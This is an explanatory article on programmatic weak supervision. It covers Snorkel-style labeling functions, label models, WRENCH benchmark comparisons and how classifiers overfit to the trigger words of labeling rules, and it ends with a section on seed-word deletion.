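# How classifiers overfit to labeling functions in weak supervision

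## Training labels written as programs

In programmatic weak supervision, people write small programs to label training examples instead of labeling them by hand, then train a classifier on the resulting labels. Each program, called a *labeling function*, takes an example and either votes for a class or abstains. A labeling function for film reviews might vote "positive" whenever the word "incredible" appears. Labeling functions are quick to write and can run on any number of examples, which makes them attractive where hand labeling needs an expert, as with medical images. However, they are sometimes wrong, and they abstain on many examples.

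The method is useful if the classifier learns more than the rules contain. For example, it might learn from reviews that include "incredible" which other words and phrases go with praise. But it may overfit to the labeling function by learning only to detect "incredible", in which case it repeats the rule's mistakes and has little basis for classifying reviews without the word.

### From unlabeled examples to a tested classifier

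*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes the pipeline that most later work follows, along with the open-source software of the same name. The user starts with *m* unlabeled examples and *n* labeling functions. A labeling function is a map λ: X → Y ∪ {∅}, where X is the set of possible examples, Y is the set of classes and ∅ is an abstention. Running every function on every example produces an *m* × *n* matrix of votes.

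Snorkel's introductory tutorial does this for YouTube comments, which the classifier has to sort into spam and legitimate comments ("ham"). Here are the votes of four of its ten functions on four comments from the data. Two of these functions vote spam, one if the comment contains "my" and the other if it contains "check" followed later by "out". The other two vote ham, one if the comment contains "song" and the other if it has fewer than five words.

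| Comment | "my" | "check … out" | "song" | Under five words | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please check out my vidios | spam | spam | – | – | spam |
| eminem new song check out my videos | spam | spam | ham | – | spam |
| 3:46 so cute! | – | – | – | ham | ham |
| This is a weird video. | – | – | – | – | none |

The next step merges the votes in each row into a single *weak label*. The simplest method is majority vote. A *label model* instead estimates how reliable each function is, without using any correct answers, and weights the votes accordingly. Its output is usually a probability, such as a 0.8 probability of spam. A row of abstentions, like the last one above, gives no weak label, and the tutorial drops such comments before training. The share of examples with at least one vote is the *coverage* of the set of functions.

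The weak labels are then used to train the *end model*, the classifier people will use on new examples. In the tutorial this is a logistic regression whose features are the words and short phrases in a comment. The end model needs only the text, so it can classify comments on which every labeling function abstains. Its features also include the trigger words, and nothing in the setup prevents it from putting all its weight on "my" and "song".

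The last step is a test on *gold labels*, which are labels taken as correct, usually because a person assigned them. The tutorial trains on comments from four videos and tests on hand-labeled comments from a fifth. Majority vote gets 84.0% of the test comments right, the label model 86.0% and the end model 94.4%. The end model learned more than the functions contained, though Snorkel calls this a toy dataset. People also must not see the test set while they write the functions. An older Snorkel tutorial warns that a score on examples consulted while writing the functions is probably too high.

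Some systems train the label model and the end model together, as *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) notes, and recent work automates the writing of the labeling functions. The basic sequence has held up well. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) still collects votes in a matrix, turns the matrix into probabilistic labels, and uses those labels to train a classifier, which is tested on held-out gold data.

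### What labeling functions look like

Keyword rules are the simplest labeling functions. Besides the functions for "my" and "song", the YouTube set has separate functions that label a comment as spam if it contains "subscribe", "http", or either "please" or "plz". The code only checks whether the letters appear anywhere in the comment, so "enemy" also triggers the "my" function.

Patterns give a little more control. The tutorial first tries the bare word "check", which voted on 25.8% of the training comments but also matched the harmless "I'm only checking the views". The exact phrase "check out" was safer and voted on 21.4%. The tutorial's final choice is the pattern in the table, which also matches "check it out" and "check me out" and voted on 23.4%. Much of the work of writing labeling functions is trading coverage against accuracy in this way.

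Labeling functions can also call existing models. Two of the YouTube functions use TextBlob, a ready-made sentiment analyser. One labels a comment ham when it scores as strongly positive, and the other when it scores as subjective. Although TextBlob wasn't designed to find spam, the subjectivity function labels 35.8% of comments, the most of the ten functions.

Database lookups are common when the task is to extract facts from text. Each example in the Spouse dataset is a pair of people named in the same sentence of a news article, and the classifier must decide whether the sentence presents them as married. One function in the older Snorkel tutorial votes "married" if the pair appears in a list of known couples from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. It votes on only about 32 of the 22,254 training pairs. The tutorial's other functions use the text. Some vote "married" when the two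 people share a last name, or when "wife", "husband" or a similar word appears between the names. Others vote "not married" on family words such as "sister".

These rules can be wrong more often than they are right. On the tutorial's hand-labeled development examples, the function that looks for "husband" or "wife" between the names was right 94 times and wrong 151 times. In a sentence like "Tom's wife met Bob", for example, "wife" appears between the names of two people who are not married to each other. The function that votes against marriage when it finds family words between the names was right on 306 of its 321 votes, but most pairs in the data are not married, so any vote against marriage is likely to be right.

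A labeling function can use different input from the classifier trained on its labels. For one task, Ratner and colleagues wrote labeling functions over radiologists' text reports and used the resulting labels to train a classifier on the X-ray images. That classifier cannot learn the functions' keywords because it never receives the text. In ordinary text classification, the functions and the classifier use the same text, so the classifier can overfit to the keywords.

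### A running example

For example, two labeling functions might label a set of 1,000 film reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative. The first labels every review that contains "incredible" as positive. It labels 100 reviews, and 90 of them are positive. The second labels every review that contains "horrible" as negative. It also labels 100 reviews, and 80 of them are negative. No review contains both words, so coverage is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The weak labels are right on 170 of those 200, or 85%. The other 800 reviews, 390 positive and 410 negative, have no weak label.

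Suppose the end model learns only the two words. On the covered reviews, it reproduces all 200 weak labels, including the 30 wrong ones. It labels a review that complains of "an incredible mess" as positive, and one that praises a thriller's "horrible, brilliant villain" as negative. It can only guess on the remaining 800 reviews, and random guesses would get about 400 right. The model therefore fits its training labels perfectly but classifies about 570 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, or 57%.

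A *labeling-function signal* is the part of the input that triggers a labeling function, together with whatever tends to occur alongside it. *Overfitting to labeling functions* is an end model's reliance on these signals at the expense of other evidence about the class. *KnowMAN* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in nearly these terms and locates it in the inputs, since repairing the labels does not by itself change which features the classifier learns from. Reliance is a matter of degree. "Incredible" is decent evidence of a positive review, and a good classifier should use it, but without ignoring "tedious" in the next sentence.

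In ordinary overfitting, a model fits accidents of its particular training examples and does worse on fresh examples from the same source. The two-word model, by contrast, does no worse on fresh reviews with weak labels, because the rule it learned holds there exactly as it did in training. More data of the same kind will not fix the problem, since another 100,000 reviews labeled by the same two functions would add about 3,000 wrong labels, all of them errors on the same two words.

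Overfitting to labeling functions also differs from memorising random label errors. If 30 of the 200 labels had been flipped at random, nothing in the text would distinguish the flipped reviews, and a model could reproduce the errors only by memorising them one by one. Methods for noisy labels often make a similar assumption, that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class. Stephan, Kougia and Roth (2022), in *SepLL*, point out that labeling functions break this assumption by definition, since their errors depend on the input. In the running example, 20 of the 110 positive reviews with a weak label have the wrong one, an error rate of 18%, but the rate is zero for those containing "incredible" and 100% for those containing "horrible". A model can therefore reproduce every error by learning the short rule that produced the labels.

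This is also why the problem doesn't show up on a test set with weak labels. Among 1,000 new reviews drawn in the same proportions, 200 have weak labels. The two-word model matches all 200 and scores 100%, while a flawless classifier matches only the 170 that are correct and scores 85%. The test ranks the worse model first and leaves out the 800 reviews on which the two-word model is guessing. Only gold labels on both covered and uncovered examples rank the two models correctly.

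### Emoticons and masked names

The difficulty is older than the term "labeling function". *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) traces labeling functions back to distant supervision, in which a single heuristic labels all the data and researchers treat its labels as free of error. The classic version uses a database as the heuristic. In an example from Stanford lecture slides (2020), the database lists Elon Musk as the founder of SpaceX. Any sentence that names both then becomes a positive example of the "founder" relation, even one in which Musk only announces a new addition to "the SpaceX arsenal".

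Labeling tweets took even less effort. In a 2009 Stanford project report, Alec Go, Richa Bhayani and Lei Huang used emoticons to label the sentiment of tweets and, according to März and colleagues, removed the emoticons from the text before training. Otherwise, a classifier could have reproduced the training label from the emoticon alone and ignored the words. In 2019, Alt, Hübner and Hennig similarly masked the names of entities for relations drawn from a database, so that a model could not memorise which pairs were in the database and had to use the rest of the sentence.

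The early remedy was to hide from the classifier the pattern that had triggered the label. Data programming, the framework behind Snorkel, appeared in 2016 and allowed many heuristics that could disagree or abstain. Researchers then put a good deal of effort into label models, which estimate how much to trust each heuristic's vote. März and colleagues objected in 2021 that Snorkel estimates how reliable the functions and their labels are but does not remove the bias in the input.

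### The WRENCH datasets

Much of the evidence on overfitting to labeling functions comes from one benchmark. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *WRENCH*, collected 22 datasets with ready-made labeling functions, 14 for classification and 8 for tagging words in a sequence. Eight of the text classification sets recur in later papers:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Labeling functions | Coverage | Average accuracy of a function |
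|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youtube | spam comments | 1,586 | 10 | 88% | 83% |
| SMS | spam text messages | 4,571 | 73 | 41% | 97% |
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 5 | 88% | 70% |
| Yelp | sentiment of business reviews | 30,400 | 8 | 83% | 73% |
| AGNews | topic of news articles | 96,000 | 9 | 69% | 82% |
| TREC | type of question | 4,965 | 68 | 95% | 76% |
| SemEval | relation between two nouns | 1,749 | 164 | 100% | 98% |
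| Spouse | marriage between two people | 22,254 | 9 | 26% | unknown |

The last column averages over individual labeling functions, so it only roughly indicates the quality of the merged labels. Spouse has no entry because its training examples have no gold labels.

The SMS labeling functions are almost always right, but each votes on about 33 messages on average, and 59% of the messages get no vote. A classifier that learned only the functions' triggers would therefore fail mainly on messages the functions don't cover. In TREC, nearly every question gets a vote, but the votes are often wrong, so the larger risk is that the classifier copies the errors.

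More than 90% of the Spouse pairs are not married, so a model that always predicts "no" would have an accuracy above 90%. For Spouse and SMS, researchers therefore report F1, which is zero for such a model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

Two papers that report results on the same dataset may have trained on quite different labels, because the dataset can come with different sets of labeling functions. Zhang and colleagues built WRENCH partly to remove this confusion. IMDb has 5 functions in WRENCH, while the version that März and colleagues used has about 6,800, drawn from lists of positive and negative words. Stephan and colleagues count 9 for the WRENCH version, because they split any function that can vote for more than one class. Spouse has 9 functions in WRENCH,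 11 in the 2017 Snorkel paper and 10 in the older tutorial. One of the tutorial's functions votes on 60% of the pairs, more than twice the share that WRENCH's nine cover together.

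## What a label model corrects and what it leaves

Majority vote weights every labeling function equally, whether it is right 95% of the time or 55%. A label model instead weights each function by its estimated accuracy, which should leave the end model with fewer wrong labels to learn from. It can estimate accuracy without gold labels from how often the functions agree with one another.

### Accuracy from agreement

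Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, set out the model that Snorkel builds on. It is a generative model, meaning that it describes how the votes could have arisen from a true class that nobody observes. An example belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. Labeling function *i* votes on it with probability βᵢ, and its vote is correct with probability αᵢ. Once the class is fixed, the functions vote independently of one another. Suppose the first function votes +1, the second votes −1 and the third abstains. The probability of these votes together with class +1 is

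½ × β₁α₁ × β₂(1 − α₂) × (1 − β₃),

and together with class −1 it is

½ × β₁(1 − α₁) × β₂α₂ × (1 − β₃).

Since the class is unknown, the fitting procedure adds the two, then searches for the values of α and β that make the whole matrix of votes most probable.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut that makes it easier to see where the information comes from. Suppose three functions vote on every example, the two classes are balanced, and each function is equally accurate on both classes. If we code each vote λ and each true class *y* as +1 or −1, the product λ*y* is +1 for a correct vote and −1 for a wrong one. The average of this product, *a*, is therefore twice the function's accuracy, minus one. Functions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have *a* = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

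Computing *a* directly would take gold labels. The product of two functions' votes does not, and because *y*² = 1, λ₁λ₂ is the same as (λ₁*y*)(λ₂*y*). If the functions err independently, the average of this product is *a*₁*a*₂. The votes alone therefore give three numbers:

- first and second functions: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- first and third: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- second and third: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *a*₁², so

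*a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8,

which is the correct accuracy of 90%. The same calculation recovers the other two. The square root leaves the sign open, since three functions that always voted the opposite way would agree just as often, so the method also assumes that the functions are better than chance on average. With more than three functions, Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over all possible triplets. Picking triplets at random instead cost 23.8 points on average.

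Bayes' rule then turns the accuracies into a *probabilistic label*. If all three functions vote positive, the example is positive with probability 0.99. If the first votes positive and the other two vote negative, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for positive and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for negative, so the example is positive with probability 0.49. Majority vote would label the first example positive and the second negative with equal confidence.

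A *noise-aware loss* passes this information to the end model. For an example with probability *p* of being positive, the loss is *p* times the usual loss for a positive label plus (1 − *p*) times the usual loss for a negative one. The example at 0.99 counts almost like a gold positive label, while the one at 0.49 gives the two classes nearly equal weight.

All of this depends on functions voting on the same examples. In the film review example, the two functions never overlap. Every pair of accuracies fits their votes equally well, so a label model cannot determine which function is more accurate.

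### Snorkel's gains and their baselines

In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues tested the approach on six tasks. Four extracted facts from text: chemical reactions, pain levels in clinical notes, diseases caused by chemicals, and marriages. Their baseline was distant supervision from a single database, except for the clinical notes task, which used an older set of text patterns. The fifth task was detecting abnormal X-rays, with labeling functions applied to the X-ray reports. The sixth was judging the sentiment of tweets about the weather, with each crowd worker treated as a labeling function.

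| Task | Baseline | End model, unweighted votes | End model, label model | End model, hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions (F1) | 17.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Clinical notes (F1) | 72.2 | 80.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals and diseases (F1) | 29.4 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Marriages (F1) | 15.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| X-rays (AUC) | – | 67.0 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Weather tweets (accuracy) | – | 62.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

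AUC is the chance, here in percent, that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one.

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 132% over earlier heuristic approaches. Most of that improvement comes from having more labeling functions. On the four text tasks, the end models gained about 100 F1 points in total over the baselines. Unweighted votes accounted for about 90 of those points, and the label model added the other 11 or so. Across all six tasks, the label model added about 3 points on average, which is useful but much less than a reader would expect from the headline figure.

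A label model can only overturn a majority label where functions disagree. Ratner and colleagues therefore expected little benefit when most examples get a single vote. They expected the same when every example gets many votes, because the majority is then nearly always right as long as the functions are better than chance on average. The benefit should be largest in between. On the X-ray reports, with 2.3 votes per example, weighting the votes raised label accuracy by 7.0 points. On the chemical reactions, with 1.2 votes per example, it raised label accuracy by only 0.1 points, yet the end model's F1 still rose by 5.5 points. Only 4% of those examples are positive, so a few corrected labels can change F1 a lot, but the labels' graded confidence probably helped too.

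### When one rule copies another

The triplet calculation goes badly wrong if functions share their mistakes. Keep the first two functions from the example above and replace the third with an exact copy of the second:

| | Independent third function | Third copies second |
|---|---|---|
| Average product, first and second | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average product, first and third | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Average product, second and third | 0.24 | 1 |
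| Estimated *a* for the first | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Estimated *a* for the second | 0.6 | 1 |
| Estimated *a* for the third | 0.4 | 1 |

The second function's estimated accuracy is now 100%, and the first function's falls from 90% to 74%. The merged labels repeat the second function's votes, so they are 80% accurate, worse than the first function alone. Majority vote would make the same mistakes here, but the label model also assigns them a probability of 100%.

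Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case with ten labeling functions. Five always vote alike and are right 50% of the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and of the other five at 50%.

Labeling functions are rarely exact copies of one another, but near-copies are fairly common. Snorkel's users wrote slight variations of the same text pattern, matched both the raw words and their dictionary forms, or drew on databases with overlapping contents. Someone who kept both "check out" and the looser "check … out" in the YouTube set would have two functions that make nearly the same errors.

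One way to handle dependencies between labeling functions is to include them in the label model. In the 2016 version, users could declare that one function resembles another, corrects it, reinforces it or never votes alongside it. Doing so raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names. Users of early Snorkel versions struggled to specify these relations by hand, so the 2017 system identifies correlated pairs from the votes. When Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 functions that different people had written for the marriage task, the label model reached an F1 of 56.6 with learned correlations, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's set. But on the chemical-disease task, the score rose as the model included more correlations and then fell as it began to overfit.

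*Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) uses an expert's upper bound on each rule's error rate instead of estimating the rules' accuracies. Many labelings of the training data are consistent with those bounds. Training alternates between moving toward the consistent labeling on which the current classifier does worst and adjusting the classifier to do better on it. If the bounds are right, the worst-case error is an upper limit on the true error. Copying a rule repeats an existing constraint, so the rule gains no extra influence.

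In a test on fetal heart recordings, with one good rule and a growing number of copies of a bad one, this method stayed fairly stable while training on averaged votes got steadily worse. With three poor rules for telling dresses from sneakers, it reached 99.6% accuracy, against 83.4% for averaging. But its caution lowered accuracy with the three original rules for the heart recordings, where it reached 80.3%, against 94.2% for averaging and 94.6% for the best rule alone.

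Arachie and Huang illustrate overfitting to a labeling function with diabetes. If obesity serves as the weak sign of the disease, they write, a model trained on it will learn to detect obesity. Worst-case training does not always prevent this. When there is a single rule with yes-or-no votes and an error bound below 50%, the labelings that satisfy the bound include one that gives every vote the same chance of being wrong. Under that labeling, any departure from the rule increases the expected error, so a classifier that can copy the rule exactly does best by copying it.

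A simpler method from the same researchers no longer considers the worst case. In *Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2020) turn each function's error rate into an equation that the labels should satisfy. They start from random labels, adjust them until the equations hold as closely as possible, and train an ordinary end model on the result. In a synthetic test, they made nine noisy copies of one function that was right between 50% and 60% of the time. End models trained with data programming or majority vote scored 50.4%, about chance, while constrained labels gave 66.8%. With independent functions, constrained labels scored 98.4%, barely above data programming's 97.8%. So the method helps when functions are strongly dependent, but it needs their error rates, which users have to know, guess or, once again, estimate from agreements.

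### Label models against majority vote

A label model's corrections matter little if the end model turns out the same without them. In WRENCH, Zhang and colleagues compared majority vote with five alternatives, both on their own and as sources of labels for end models. The five were data programming, FlyingSquid (Fu and colleagues' triplet method), weighted majority vote, MeTaL (a later label model from the Snorkel group) and Dawid–Skene (a 1979 method for combining labels from human annotators). The end models below are BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models. Each score averages accuracy on some datasets with F1 on others. For the end models, it is the better of two such averages, one from training on hard labels and the other from training on probabilities.

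| Method | Alone, 14 datasets | BERT, 10 text datasets | RoBERTa, 10 text datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Weighted majority vote | 53.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Dawid–Skene | 53.4 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Data programming | 55.5 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| MeTaL | 58.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| FlyingSquid | 45.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

MeTaL is slightly ahead when the merged votes are the final prediction, but majority vote has the best average when BERT or RoBERTa trains on the merged votes.

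The averages hide uneven results across datasets. With BERT, data programming scores 32.0 on the SMS spam data, where majority vote scores 94.9. Without that dataset, data programming would average slightly higher than majority vote, at 71.1 against 70.3. The SMS functions rarely vote on the same message, so a label model has little to learn from, which may well explain the low score. These results suggest that label models can help but are unreliable.

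Label models can help a lot on particular data, but their effect varies so much that a result from one dataset is a poor guide to the next. On the marriage task, Fu and colleagues report an F1 of 49.6 for an end model trained with FlyingSquid and 19.3 with majority vote. In WRENCH, RoBERTa trained on FlyingSquid's labels for the Spouse data scores zero. The Snorkel paper, with a different set of functions for the same task, found a gain of only 1.4 points over unweighted votes.

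Zhang and colleagues also generated labeling functions artificially for the Yelp and YouTube data. When they chose the most accurate functions, all the label models did about equally well. The results differed widely when they chose functions that were strongly correlated, or whose accuracy varied a lot between groups of similar examples, and the newer label models did better in those cases. They did not train end models in this comparison, however, so the advantage might not have carried over to the final classifier.

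More accurate labels don't reliably produce a better end model. In their 2020 experiments on IMDb, Arachie and Huang trained on every review containing one of their keywords and tested on the rest. Data programming and majority vote produced training labels of nearly the same accuracy, 69.3% and 70.2%, but the end models trained on them scored 62.3% and 72.4%, respectively. End models scored 74.0% with constrained labels and 82.0% with gold labels.

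Recent comparisons have not overturned the WRENCH result. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) compared label models, including Snorkel's and FlyingSquid, on a benchmark of more realistic tasks, and majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best. Lam and colleagues found in 2026 that majority vote gave the best or nearly the best end model in most settings, although Dawid–Skene's labels were more accurate on financial text (64.1% against 59.5%).

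The clearest recent evidence in favor of label models is a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), where Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels 6 to 7 points more often than majority vote. The simulated annotators were independent, each item had at least three votes, and no end model was trained on the labels, so conditions were nearly ideal. Practitioners still use label models. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for errors in database-query benchmarks, uses one to combine the votes of its labeling functions. Its designers based the functions on different kinds of evidence, so functions from different categories have an average correlation of only 0.081.

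Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, conclude that combining the votes is not the important part of weak supervision. That seems about right on average. Across the nine WRENCH text datasets that have gold training labels, BERT averages 78.7 when trained on majority-vote labels and 91.0 when trained on gold labels. This 12.3-point gap is far larger than the gap between majority vote and the methods that score closest to it.

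### The trigger words still predict the label

Suppose a label model learned the true accuracies of both functions in the running example. It would give every review with "incredible" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and every review with "horrible" a 0.2 probability. The ten negative reviews that contain "incredible" would also get 0.9, because the functions vote the same way on them as on the 90 positive ones.

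A two-word model can reproduce these probabilities exactly, which gives it the lowest possible training loss, since the noise-aware loss is smallest when the prediction equals the label's probability. A better model might lower its estimate for "an incredible mess" to 0.3 because of the word "mess", but this would increase its training loss.

Adding labeling functions can fix individual labels. If a third function voted positive on "brilliant", and the label model estimated that it was more reliable than the "horrible" rule, the thriller with the "horrible, brilliant villain" would get the right label. But the label would still depend only on which of three words appear in the review. In general, the votes determine the merged label and the text determines each vote, so a classifier that detects the triggers can predict the label without learning anything else about the class.

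In 2016, Ratner and colleagues noted the common view that neural networks overfit to the biases of imperfect rules, and reported that data programming can mitigate the problem. Their baseline put the functions in a fixed order and used the first vote as the label. On relation extraction from news, with the same neural network, data programming raised precision from 37.7% to 47.5% and F1 from 32.7 to 35.8. The functions conflicted on only 0.15% of the examples, so few labels can have changed class. Most of the gain presumably came from lower confidence in the labels of weak functions, which keeps the network from learning a bad rule too firmly. We cannot tell from a higher overall score whether the network used evidence beyond the triggers.

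Their theory sets the issue aside with an assumption. They prove that, under certain conditions, the end model improves with more unlabeled data at the same rate as an ordinary classifier improves with more gold labels. One of the conditions is

*y* ⊥ *f*(*x*) | λ(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) stands for the features that the end model uses. In words, once the votes are known, the features carry no further information about the class. This makes the noise-aware loss a faithful stand-in for the true loss, because 0.9 is then the right probability for every review with "incredible", including those with "mess". The assumption also covers the 800 reviews without a vote. Among them, "tedious" would have to be no evidence of a negative review.

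Lang and colleagues object that if this assumption were true, training a classifier would gain nothing, because the weak label would already contain everything the input reveals about the class. No classifier could predict better than the label model, and on examples without votes, none could do better than always guessing the more common class. They state the assumption in terms of the merged label, whereas the 2016 paper conditions on the full set of votes, but their argument applies to both versions. Their error bounds replace the assumption with conditions on the data and the classifier.

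The one exception to the objection is when the labeling functions cannot run on new examples, as with an X-ray that has no report yet. A classifier is still useful then. The objection does apply to ordinary text classification, but the Snorkel paper contains a counterexample to its assumption. All 33 labeling functions abstain on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration" in the chemical-disease data, yet a neural network trained on Snorkel's labels correctly identified magnesium as a cause of the disease. The network must have used information in the sentence that the votes did not contain.

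## How a classifier learns the rule, and what deleting its words shows

The neural network that picked out magnesium learned more than its labels contained. Its training loss didn't require this, because the loss only measures agreement with the weak labels. In the film review example, a classifier can match every weak label by detecting just two words.

Suppose we compare a classifier's predictions with the 200 weak labels. Let *c* be the number of wrong labels it corrects, out of 30, and *b* the number of correct labels it contradicts, out of 170. Then

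training error = (*c* + *b*) / 200

true error on covered reviews = (30 − *c* + *b*) / 200.

Contradicting a correct label raises both the true error and the training error. Correcting a wrong label lowers the true error but raises the training error by the same amount, so training pushes *c* toward zero along with *b*. The 800 uncovered reviews do not affect the training error.

Here are three possible classifiers. The middle one corrects half of the wrong labels, and we assume it is right on 80% of the uncovered reviews.

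| Classifier | Training error | True error, covered | True error, uncovered | True error, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the two keywords | 0% | 15% | 50% | 43% |
| Corrects half of the wrong labels | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Knows the true class | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The training error ranks them in exactly the wrong order.

In practice, classifiers minimise a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, but this loss also favours the keywords over the true class. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. A logistic regression with weight *w* on "incredible" and −*w* on "horrible" has an average loss of 0.13 when *w* is 2 and 0.02 when *w* is 4, and the loss keeps falling toward zero as *w* grows. A classifier that predicts from the true class alone can't get below 0.42, which it reaches by giving positive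 reviews an 82% chance of a positive label and negative reviews an 89% chance of a negative one.

Other words also gain some weight during training. Each update to a logistic regression changes a word's weight in proportion to the remaining error on the reviews that contain it. "Brilliant" therefore gains weight early if it appears mostly in reviews labeled positive, but gains little more once the two keywords have brought the error close to zero. Lang and colleagues note that the outcome depends on details of training, such as whether there is a penalty on large weights. The usual penalty grows with the square of each weight, so a weight of 4 on one word adds a penalty of 16, while weights of 2 on two words add only 8. This favors spreading weight over several words. Starting from a pretrained language model can also lead to a better classifier.

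### Errors that follow a rule

Lang and colleagues point out that a review's text determines whether a labeling function mislabels it, so the probability of an error on any given review is either 0 or 1.

A common remedy for noisy labels shows why this matters. It uses a *noise matrix*, which gives the share of each true class that receives each label. These are the figures for the covered film reviews:

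| True class | Labeled positive | Labeled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (110 reviews) | 90 (82%) | 20 (18%) |
| Negative (90 reviews) | 10 (11%) | 80 (89%) |

During training, the method multiplies the classifier's class probabilities by this matrix before comparing them with the weak label. If the classifier gives a review a 100% probability of being positive, the predicted probability of a positive weak label is only 82%, so a negative label adds less to the loss than it would without the matrix. If the errors fell at random within each class, a classifier that always assigned 100% probability to the true class would have the lowest possible loss.

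But the errors in the example depend on the keywords, and the correction fails even with the exact matrix. The classifier that always predicts the true class has a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.16 for the two-word classifier, which predicts the weak label on all 200 reviews with as much confidence as the matrix allows.

Experiments with BERT also support this. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) replaced 70% of the labels on a set of English news articles with random wrong ones, and test accuracy fell by only about 10%. The articles cover four topics, so among articles on any one topic, the right label was still the most common, at 30%, compared with about 23% for each wrong label.

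Zhu and colleagues also trained BERT on Hausa news, with labels that came from word lists. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" to texts that named African countries or capitals. About half of the labels were wrong, and accuracy was as much as 35% lower than with clean labels. They tried four methods for handling noise and gave one of them the exact noise matrix. On the word-list labels, the best method beat plain BERT by less than 1.5%.

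A likely reason appears in the training losses. Early in training, BERT had a much higher loss on randomly wrong labels than on correct ones, so ranking examples by loss separated the two well, with an AUC above 90%. The separation was much poorer with word-list labels, because BERT fitted correct and wrong labels at similar speeds. This also limits *early stopping*, which means ending training before a model memorises the wrong labels. Early stopping works if the model learns the class before the errors, but a model that learns a keyword rule learns the rule's errors at the same time.

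However, the English set has 108,000 training articles and the Hausa set has about 2,000 short texts, for which Zhu and colleagues used a multilingual version of BERT. Some of the difference in results may come from these factors rather than from the datasets' errors.

### The same errors, placed at random

A cleaner test keeps the documents fixed and changes only which ones are mislabeled. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, ran this test on labels from *seed matching*, a simple form of keyword labeling. The user lists a few *seed words* for each class, and a document gets the class whose seed words appear in it most often. In their newsgroup data, "windows" is a seed word for computing, so a post about power windows in cars gets the label "computer". "Circuit" is a seed word for science, so a post about a circuit judge's order at an abortion protest gets the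 label "science".

Dong and colleagues wanted to use the classifier's own confidence to find such errors. The usual procedure is to train a classifier on all the weak labels, keep the ones it is most confident in, and train again on those. When the newsgroup posts were sorted into five broad topics, a perfect selection, which keeps only the correct weak labels, gave an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 80.5% for keeping all of them.

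For the control, they took the gold labels of the same documents and flipped some at random. The resulting labels had the same overall error rate as the seed-matching labels, the same error rate within each class, and the same rate at which each class was mislabeled as each other class. They then trained one classifier on each set of labels and counted the errors among the labels each classifier was most confident in.

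The classifier trained on labels with random flips reliably identified which labels were correct, while the one trained on seed-matching labels did not. The two sets of labels covered the same documents and had the same number of errors of each kind, and therefore the same noise matrix, so the difference must come from the link between the errors and the seed words. This is probably the most direct evidence that classifiers learn the rule, and that the amount of noise is not the main problem.

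### Deleting the seed words

If the seed words cause the trouble, we can remove them. In *seed deletion*, Dong and colleagues delete the assigned class's seed words from each weakly labeled document and keep the label. They then train a classifier on the shortened documents and use its confidence to select labels.

In the film review example, this means deleting "incredible" from 100 reviews that keep their positive label, and "horrible" from 100 that keep their negative label. The classifier can then no longer use these words to predict the labels. If the remaining text depends only on whether the reviewer liked the film, the counts in the noise matrix above apply. Of the 110 reviews that read as positive, 90 have a positive label, and of the 90 that read as negative, 80 have a negative label. Predicting the true class is now the best way to fit the labels, although it still leaves a training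 error of 15%.

Deletion thus turns errors that follow a rule into errors that look random, and it makes the wrong labels easy to find. The review that contained "an incredible mess" now contains "an mess" and still has a positive label. The classifier gives reviews like this an 11% chance of being positive, so its confidence in the label is low and the selection drops the review. In the ideal case, its confidence is at least 82% for all 170 correct labels and at most 18% for the 30 wrong ones, so the most confident half contains no errors. The two-word classifier is almost certain of every label, so if it selected half of them, about 15 of the 100 would be wrong, the same rate as before.

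The method deletes only the seed words of the assigned class, which could turn one class's seed words into predictors of another class. Suppose a review contains "incredible" twice and "horrible" once. It gets a positive label, and deletion removes "incredible" but leaves "horrible". Reviews with a negative label never contain "horrible" after deletion, so the word would predict a positive label perfectly. Such overlaps may be too rare to do much harm, and deleting the seed words of every class would avoid the problem.

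### Deleting words at random

The seed words are sometimes unknown, because a user kept them private or they were lost when the data changed hands. Dong and colleagues found that deleting most of the words at random also works.

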